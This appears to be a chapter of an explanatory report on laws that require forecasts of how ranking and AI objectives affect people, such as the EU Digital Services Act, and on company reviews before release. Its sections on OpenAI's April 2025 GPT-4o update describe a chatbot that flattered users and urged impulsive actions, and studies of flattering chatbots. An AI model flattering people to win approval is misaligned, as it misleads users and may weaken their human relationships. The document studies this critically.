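Most companies decide for themselves whether to forecast how a new objective will affect people, but a few laws require some of this analysis. The broadest is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which covers online services in the European Union (EU). Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services and enforces the duties.

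### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 34, each designated company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. In the text published by the Council of the EU, these include the spread of illegal content, serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, and any actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health and minors. Because foreseeable effects count, a company has to forecast them and can't just wait for complaints. It must also consider how the design of its recommender systems influences each risk, so the assessment has to cover the ranking objective.

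The DSA Observatory, a research project, points out in *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* that "systemic risk" is open to wide interpretation. Article 34 doesn't specify how much lonelier or more hostile users would have to become for the risk to count, or how to compare a slight harm to millions with a severe harm to a few. It requires diligence but prescribes no method, so one company might run a trial and another might hold a meeting.

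A company must make the assessment every year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. It must send the Commission a report before launching such a feature, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Facebook's 2018 ranking change would probably have qualified. X's frequent changes to its weights are a less clear case, because each is small and the article doesn't define "functionality" or "critical". The company makes the first judgement about which changes count, and the rest can wait up to a year for the next assessment.

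Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These may include testing and adapting the recommender. Once a year, the company must pay for an independent audit. The auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. They grade the company's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. After any grade except positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations, or explain why it won't.

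The weak point is the standard auditors apply. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), they should derive their criteria from the benchmarks the company itself uses to monitor compliance. If the company meets those benchmarks but the auditors have reservations about them, the grade is "positive with comments". An audit can therefore confirm that a company met its own benchmarks even if it chose poor ones.

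ChatGPT now comes under the same law. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. OpenAI would then have to assess how training a chatbot to win users' approval affects their well-being. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

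### The app that paid people to watch

In spring 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* describes its rewards programme, which was for adults. Users earned points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. According to the South China Morning Post's *EU launches probe, threatens to suspend TikTok Lite app's 'addictive' rewards*, users could also earn rewards by logging in every day for ten days, and the rewards for watching stopped after 60 to 85 minutes a day.

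TikTok could have made a rough forecast without any new research. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song had already found that paying people to use social media less had a lasting effect, so paying them to use it more could plausibly have a lasting effect too. In the simplified model of habit given earlier, a reward that at first added 20 minutes a day would eventually raise daily use from 100 minutes to 140. After the reward ended, use would be 120 minutes on the first day, then 110 and 105 on the next two. These numbers are invented, but TikTok could have measured real ones in a short trial.

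On 17 April 2024 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for TikTok Lite, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the app's rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later, and in August it promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*.

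The Commission could act within days because a missing assessment is easy to prove. It never had to show that the rewards were addictive, and the case ended without a ruling on whether they were. TikTok would have been much harder to stop if it had filed a poor assessment on time. The Commission's more recent cases test whether the law can also be enforced against poor assessments.

### When the assessment exists but falls short

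On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that this was a "categorically false and entirely meritless" picture of the platform (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

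On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram. It found that their owner, Meta, had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published by the European Commission on 6 November, describes the case most relevant to objectives. The case concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in, say, sadness or weight loss by recommending more and more of the same. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke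 neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission said the company had failed to analyse them properly.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists suggested changes that include disabling viewing time as a signal and regularly testing the algorithm. In effect, the Commission is asking TikTok to replace its proxy, and the new one would need testing too, since ranking Twitter posts by stated preferences did little to reduce attacks on readers' political opponents.

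TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. All these findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it confirms a breach. TikTok had not formally responded by mid-November, when Dittmer (2026) wrote *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

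TikTok publishes its assessments, so readers can judge part of the dispute themselves. Isola (2026) examined the 2025 assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to all "online engagement risks", a category that includes long hours of use, social comparison, dangerous challenges and repeated exposure to similar videos. It rated their severity as medium-high, their probability as likely and the risk left after its safeguards as medium. It based the last rating partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But seeing similar videos repeatedly can do harm even if none of them breaks a rule, and removal counts don't measure that exposure.

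A more useful assessment would estimate how likely similar videos are to follow one another. Suppose that after a user watches a sad video, each following video is also sad with probability 0.8. The chance of five more in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A safeguard that lowered the probability to 0.6 would cut that chance to 8% without changing the number of removals.

Before launching a new ranking, TikTok could run test accounts through it to see what it recommends. Amnesty International, where Dittmer works, found that a child's test account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Predicting how much worse a real teenager would feel is harder, and these tests can't measure it.

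### Narrower duties elsewhere

The scope of such duties varies widely across four other laws: the EU's AI Act, the UK's Online Safety Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Law | Who must assess | When | Effects covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before features likely to have a critical impact | Rights, elections, public health, minors, well-being and others | Paid auditors and the Commission |
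| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Mainly public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and insurers | Before first use of a high-risk system | Fundamental rights | National authorities |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search engines and services where users share content | Before any significant change to design or operation | Illegal content and harm to children | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Before a system goes into use | Rights, health, economic interests and the environment | Mostly the department itself, which publishes the result |
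| California's act | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Before or at the release of a new model | Catastrophes | The state's attorney general |

The AI Act's version is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The organisation that uses a system must carry it out, even if another company built the system. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will supervise it and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. A public office that used AI to decide who gets benefits would need an assessment, but a social media company would not need one for its feed. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

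Such an assessment could include evidence like Zezulka and Genin's simulation of Swiss unemployment, but the AI Act doesn't require anything like it. An office could list women as an affected group and describe the risk of discrimination without estimating how the system would change the gap between women's and men's unemployment.

In Britain, a service must reassess its risks before any "significant" change, which sounds like a lower threshold than the DSA's "critical impact". The assessment must address the proposed change, not just the service in general. For children, it must consider features such as autoplay that affect how much they use the service. But the duty doesn't cover lawful content that harms adults or political debate. Had it applied in 2018, Facebook could have satisfied it without asking how Polish parties would react to the new ranking.

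Canada's *algorithmic impact assessment* is a questionnaire about a system's purpose, data and likely effects. Officials' answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a person make the final decision. The questionnaire is quick and makes systems easy to compare, but a department can get its score without estimating any effect, and an answer based on a confident guess receives the same points as one based on a trial.

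US oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, deals mainly with security. Federal testing focuses on dangers such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. California's act covers "catastrophic" risks, broadly those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Neither would cover a small harm to many people, such as a chatbot making ten million people slightly lonelier.

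### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for any law of this kind. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so embedded in people's lives that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. On this view, a company that assesses a new objective before release will confidently describe minor harms and miss the serious ones.

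The first half of the dilemma holds for only some effects of an objective. Users' average response in the first weeks is fairly predictable, but predicting how political parties will behave a year later is much closer to the problem the royal commission faced. A law can reasonably require the first kind of forecast. Requiring the second would mostly produce guesswork, though a company could at least list who has a reason to adapt and plan to watch them.

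The second half of the dilemma looks weaker for software than for roads, since an engineer can restore an old ranking weight in minutes. But the arrangements that form around the weight become hard to change. Creators build businesses on what a feed rewards, and a company comes to depend on the revenue. Managers may also refuse to give up gains in the metric, as Zuckerberg did with "meaningful social interactions". Nobody relies on the new ranking before launch, which is a good reason to do the analysis then, even if it is less accurate than a later one.

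### The charge of box-ticking

Critics also say, with some justification, that these duties produce documents rather than knowledge. TikTok's single rating for a whole category of risks, audits that start from the company's own benchmarks and Canada's points system all let an organisation comply without learning much. The EU's first official report on systemic risks relied on data from the platforms. Its conclusion, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*, was that platforms were generally managing the risks effectively. When the Commission investigated TikTok and Meta more closely, its preliminary conclusion was the opposite.

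Even a poor document can be useful to a regulator. TikTok wrote that repeated exposure to similar videos might harm users, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk. Companies must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. This gives them a reason to write vaguely or avoid studies that might embarrass them.

Dittmer proposes setting binding standards for platform design and making companies prove with specific evidence that they meet them. At present, regulators have to prove that a company has broken the law, even though they haven't first set clear standards. Binding standards would work well for known harms, such as night-time use by minors, and less well for harms nobody has thought of yet.

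Regulators could also ask companies to predict, before launch, how much night-time use, reported loneliness or hostile posts will change, and to give a numerical range. Afterwards the company would publish what happened. A company that predicted a 1% rise in night-time use and saw a 15% rise would have to explain the difference, and regulators would learn whose forecasts to trust. Outside researchers could check some of the results, since the DSA gives them a right to certain platform data. Companies might give very wide ranges, but a range from no effect to serious harm would itself be a good reason to launch slowly.

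### Releasing in stages

Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better, so that mistakes do little harm. For an AI system, this suggests releasing it to a few people first, measuring the effects, and expanding the release only if the effects stay within limits set beforehand.

Suppose a country has 10 million users, and 1% of them have a serious sleep problem in a typical month. A new feature would raise this to 1.05%, which is 5,000 more people at full release. The table shows the chance of detecting the rise at each stage, with the usual 5% significance test and a comparison group of the same size.

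| Share with the feature | People with the feature | Extra people harmed | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 50 | 20% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 500 | 94% |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 2,500 | nearly 100% |

A company that went straight from 1% to everyone would probably miss the problem. One that stopped at 10% to check would very likely find it, after harming 500 people instead of 5,000. So the stages have to be large enough to reveal the harm, and somebody has to measure sleep, which a company's logs don't record directly.

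Staging works less well for effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the new version, such as parties rewriting their posts. Releasing a feature to whole countries in turn would help. TikTok Lite's launch in France and Spain was such a release, but the Commission still expected an assessment first. Article 34 doesn't specify whether a trial on 1% of users also counts as "deploying" a feature. A sensible rule would require a short assessment before the first stage and a fuller one that includes the results so far before each expansion.

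Restoring the old version doesn't always undo the effects of the new one. For example, people who tried X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to. Even a brief trial can do lasting damage to a person who wrongly loses a benefit or a place in a health programme. A regulator should therefore ask whether a company can reverse a feature's effects as well as its code, and require more evidence before release if it can't.

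Staged release can also delay protection when the new feature is a safeguard. TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a comparison group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin reports that, according to an internal TikTok review, the group included a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. But a company that withholds a safeguard to measure its effect needs a deadline for giving it to everyone, and a rule for ending the comparison early if it seems to work.

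## What companies do before release, and what stands in the way

Companies mostly design their own reviews of a new objective, even where the law requires an assessment, and they rarely report publicly how those reviews went. Two reviews are unusually well documented because OpenAI described one after a mistake and Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal papers about the other.

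### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and reviewed its April update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, among other qualities. The signals and their weights form the objective. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory of earlier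 chats and the freshness of its data.

The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
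| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

No test measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of release reviews. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for flattery either. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' unease.

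The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, and the update's training had rewarded answers that earned good ones. A high score on that measure therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better for anyone.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a sensible aim, but at launch OpenAI would still have to rely on a surrogate for long-term satisfaction.

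### What OpenAI promised and what it tests now

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release reviews, try an "alpha" stage for volunteers, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

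OpenAI has since broadened its reviews. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported progress in reducing sycophancy. That October it added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm or their attachment to it. Graders check every reply, because problems may appear only after many exchanges. Separate tests cover users under 18. In April 2025 a model could pass review without such tests.

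The tests can measure how often the model's replies break OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, but not how many people come to rely on ChatGPT or whether they see less of their friends. None of the headings in the card's sections on safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing them, but an outsider can't confirm from those headings that it has kept its promise.

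The same card describes how OpenAI forecast Astra's behaviour as a coding assistant by simulating its use on more than 54,000 internal tasks and counting signs of misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many serious flags as the previous model. A company could forecast flattery in the same way, by giving a new model last month's requests for advice and counting how often it endorses a bad plan. This would predict the model's responses but not how people act on them.

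### What happens to people who use a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran experiments on outcomes that the GPT-4o review had not measured. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. The three chatbots used an earlier version of GPT-4o, each with different instructions, so the study doesn't evaluate the April update. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

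People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot making people feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did, which made human company seem less special. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as someone close to them.

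The satisfaction result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The researchers registered the measure in advance as exploratory, and it was one of many. Satisfaction was measured in the weekly surveys, but the people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the comparison can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect is probably smaller for someone who mostly asks for recipes.

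In another of their experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. People who picked it tended to find it understanding and easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to think it gave the most useful advice. If a company asks users in a small trial which model they prefer, the results will therefore tend to favour flattery, as OpenAI's did.

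Evidence on longer use is only correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use went with slightly lower well-being. Through this path, each standard deviation of earlier use was associated with a tiny decrease in well-being, 0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for much of the connection.

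Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being together in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. People may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated. The earlier experiment, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, is better evidence that chatbots take time from human contact, because those users saw more people in person. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such difference between sycophantic and neutral chatbots, so the lost time may come from using any chatbot, sycophantic or not.

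### How Facebook chose its weights

In 2018, Facebook hoped that its "meaningful social interactions" objective would revive commenting as well as bring friends closer. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 about how staff settled on the objective's weights in just over a month.

They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

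The weights fit the survey badly in two respects. People had said that who responded to a post mattered more than how they responded, yet a "significant" comment earned 30 times as many points as a like. A comment needed only five different words to count as significant. The multiplier for total strangers was 0.3, so a significant comment from a stranger still earned 9 points, and two strangers trading ten insults could earn a post 90 points. Many people had also said they cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as contact between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Facebook still gave 5 points for a plain reshare and up to 30 for one with text.

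Before launch, Facebook tested the metric three times on some of its users, at different strengths. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A survey that doesn't ask about content can't distinguish a friendly conversation from an argument.

One Facebook employee saw the danger without any data, and asked colleagues whether counting an emoji reaction as five likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. Facebook kept the weight. This table shows what staff learned and what they did afterwards, based on the accounts by Metz, Nieman Lab, and Hagey and Horwitz.

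| Date | Finding or decision |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India |
| November 2018 | Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed |
| Early 2019 | Raising the metric no longer made people visit more often |
| April 2019 | European parties said that the ranking rewarded provocative, low-quality posts |
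| 2019 | Posts that drew "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook removed a boost for political and health posts likely to spread through chains of reshares |
| September 2020 | Staff announced that "angry" reactions would count for nothing |

After the last change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. So the company had spent nearly three years using a weight that it apparently could have dropped without making users less active.

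Reason objects that the same weight applied to "love" reactions, which users clicked 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook mainly promoted anger. The small number of angry reactions may also explain why removing their weight didn't reduce activity. But a rare reaction can still do harm if it is concentrated on news and politics, as "angry" seems to have been.

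Adding a rule afterwards did not always help. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

### Facebook's defence

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", that it was based on a significant amount of research, and that the company had kept refining the formula. An internal note from November 2019 described the metric as "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue, daily users and time spent looking at the feed. The claim about time spent looking at the feed seems to conflict with the Wall Street Journal's report that time on Facebook fell. Both could be true if people watched fewer videos but read more posts, or if the note compared users with a group that had kept the old ranking.

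Clegg (2021), writing as Facebook's vice president of global affairs, gave a broader defence in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. Clegg denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm to other goals than good, and said it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research.

Clegg is right that a company needn't adopt every idea its researchers have, and Facebook did act on some of theirs, including the changes it made in 2020. But the weight on "angry" reactions is a poor example of a hard trade-off, because Facebook found no drawback when it finally removed it. The company could have learned this from a trial in 2018.

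### Incentives and deadlines

Companies have commercial reasons not to act on bad news. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said that executives had built large social science teams because they believed that knowing what was wrong would lead to improvements, but that the teams met resistance inside the company (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" is an example.

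Users can add to the pressure. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available after protests from people who were fond of it. Silberling (2026) reports in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the company withdrew it the following February. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of all OpenAI's models.

Release cycles are short, but that is a better reason to skip long studies than to skip short ones. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. A year-long survey like Zhang and colleagues' can't fit between updates, but a three-week experiment like Ibrahim and colleagues' could if the company had the questions and volunteers ready beforehand. Even the month or so that Facebook allowed for its metric would have been long enough for a survey like the one Milli and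 colleagues ran on Twitter.

### Findings that can end up in court

A company that studies the harm it does creates a record that others may use against it. In October 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over harm to young users, and their complaint quoted the company's own research. According to Silberling, several lawsuits about self-harm and delusions centre on GPT-4o. Lawyers in those cases will want to know what OpenAI's staff had noticed and when.

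The evidence on whether this makes companies do less research is less clear. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had discouraged or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. These accounts could both be accurate, since a company can approve many studies and still steer them away from the most damaging questions.

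Fear of exposure can also improve an objective. According to a document quoted by Metz, Facebook staff asked the communications department in July 2020 whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" reactions would be more "externally defendable", and they chose 0. The prospect of outside criticism gives a company a reason to drop a weight that looks bad, though it can also discourage the company from finding out which weights are bad.

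### Secret objectives and closed data

When Facebook announced its new ranking, Mosseri named comments, shares and reactions as signals but gave no weights. Outsiders learned the weights from the leak three years later. OpenAI has likewise named kinds of reward signal without publishing their weights. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

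Companies have good reason to keep their formulas secret, since people who know a formula can game it. Facebook, for example, wanted to penalise posts that begged for comments. But publishers could see from their own traffic what the feed rewarded, and BuzzFeed's chief executive had described the problem accurately by the autumn of 2018. Researchers had no traffic figures, so it took them much longer to find out.

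Outside researchers can study a chatbot fairly cheaply by renting a model and giving it their own instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a median of $12 an hour, plus $10 for finishing. If each of the 12 sessions took 15 minutes, that comes to $46 a person, or roughly $50,000 for the thousand or so people who used a chatbot. But they could test only a prompt that imitated flattery, not OpenAI's reward signals, because only OpenAI can train GPT-4o with and without one of those signals.

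Studying a feed takes more work for outside researchers than for the company that runs it. In an April 2026 lecture about the trial by Stray and colleagues, Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan described the engineering needed to filter content, the difficulty of constructing good outcome measures, and the work of coordinating several institutions and platforms. Facebook could have run the same comparison by changing a setting for some of its users.

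Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to narrow this gap for the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers can apply directly to the company for public data, such as public posts, but must apply through a national regulator for anything else. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and are studying systemic risks in the EU. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

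Researchers' access to public data has worked poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Access to internal data became possible only in late October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, nearly three years after the act became law.

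Those rules list the results of A/B tests on new features as an example of data researchers may request, and an analyst of objectives would want exactly that data. However, researchers can obtain only data that the company already has. If Facebook had never surveyed anyone about a ranking, Article 40 would not require it to start. Applications also take months, so they will seldom succeed before a launch.

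### Many signals and no fixed use

A general-purpose assistant is harder to analyse than a feed. Facebook could rescore old posts with its new ranking weights, but a chatbot's developer cannot calculate its answers from the reward signals. The developer has to train the model first and then find out how it behaves.

Changes can also do harm in combination. OpenAI suspects that its changes to feedback, memory and data, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.40 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.15. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

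| Changes included | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Any one | 0.25 |
| Any two | 0.10 |
| All three | −0.05 |

Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the model learns to flatter only when all three changes are combined. A team that tested the changes singly or in pairs, and checked only whether the model flattered people, would approve all of them. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to train a model on each. Teams can instead test the final combination, as OpenAI did, and also track how far the flattering answer scores below the other one, which OpenAI did not do.

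People also keep finding new uses for an assistant. If flattery affects people only in some uses, its average effect is

average effect = Σ (share of people with that use) × (effect in that use)

The same model can have a different average effect depending on how many of its users ask for personal advice. Flattery might lower satisfaction with human contact only among those users. If it lowers theirs by 0.19 points, the difference Ibrahim and colleagues found, the average across all users falls by about 0.01 points when they are 5% of users and by about 0.04 when they are 20%. A more affirming model may also attract more of these conversations, so the share of such users may depend on the objective too. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

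*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and gradually moved to personal matters, often without noticing. Some had given up therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. The study included only people who already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how common the shift is. It does show that the right comparison for judging a chatbot's effect depends on the user, because a chatbot may replace a better conversation for someone with close friends and no conversation at all for someone else.

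### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything, and that it learns about subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and about what matters to users from real use. The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support, because a weekend of ordinary use exposed a problem that four kinds of review had missed or dismissed. The company could also undo the change quickly.

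The argument is strongest for effects that people notice and complain about. Users could recognise flattery, but they wouldn't notice a fall of 0.19 points in satisfaction with their friends, or think to press the thumbs-down button because of it. Facebook's staff learned a good deal from years of real use, but the company still gave weight to "angry" reactions until 2020.

To learn about less visible effects, a company also has to survey people it has kept on the old version. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal document about surveying such a group, a "holdout" from 2018, so Facebook knew how to do this. But a holdout started at launch protects only the people in it, and the company is experimenting on everyone else if it expects to learn from them.

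ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update. The optional alpha stage that OpenAI later proposed could have let a few thousand of them try the new model for a weekend before the launch. Volunteers may be unusually keen on new features, so the company would have to ask them specifically about flattery instead of waiting for complaints. It would also have to be willing to postpone the launch if they disliked the model, or if they liked it because it flattered them.
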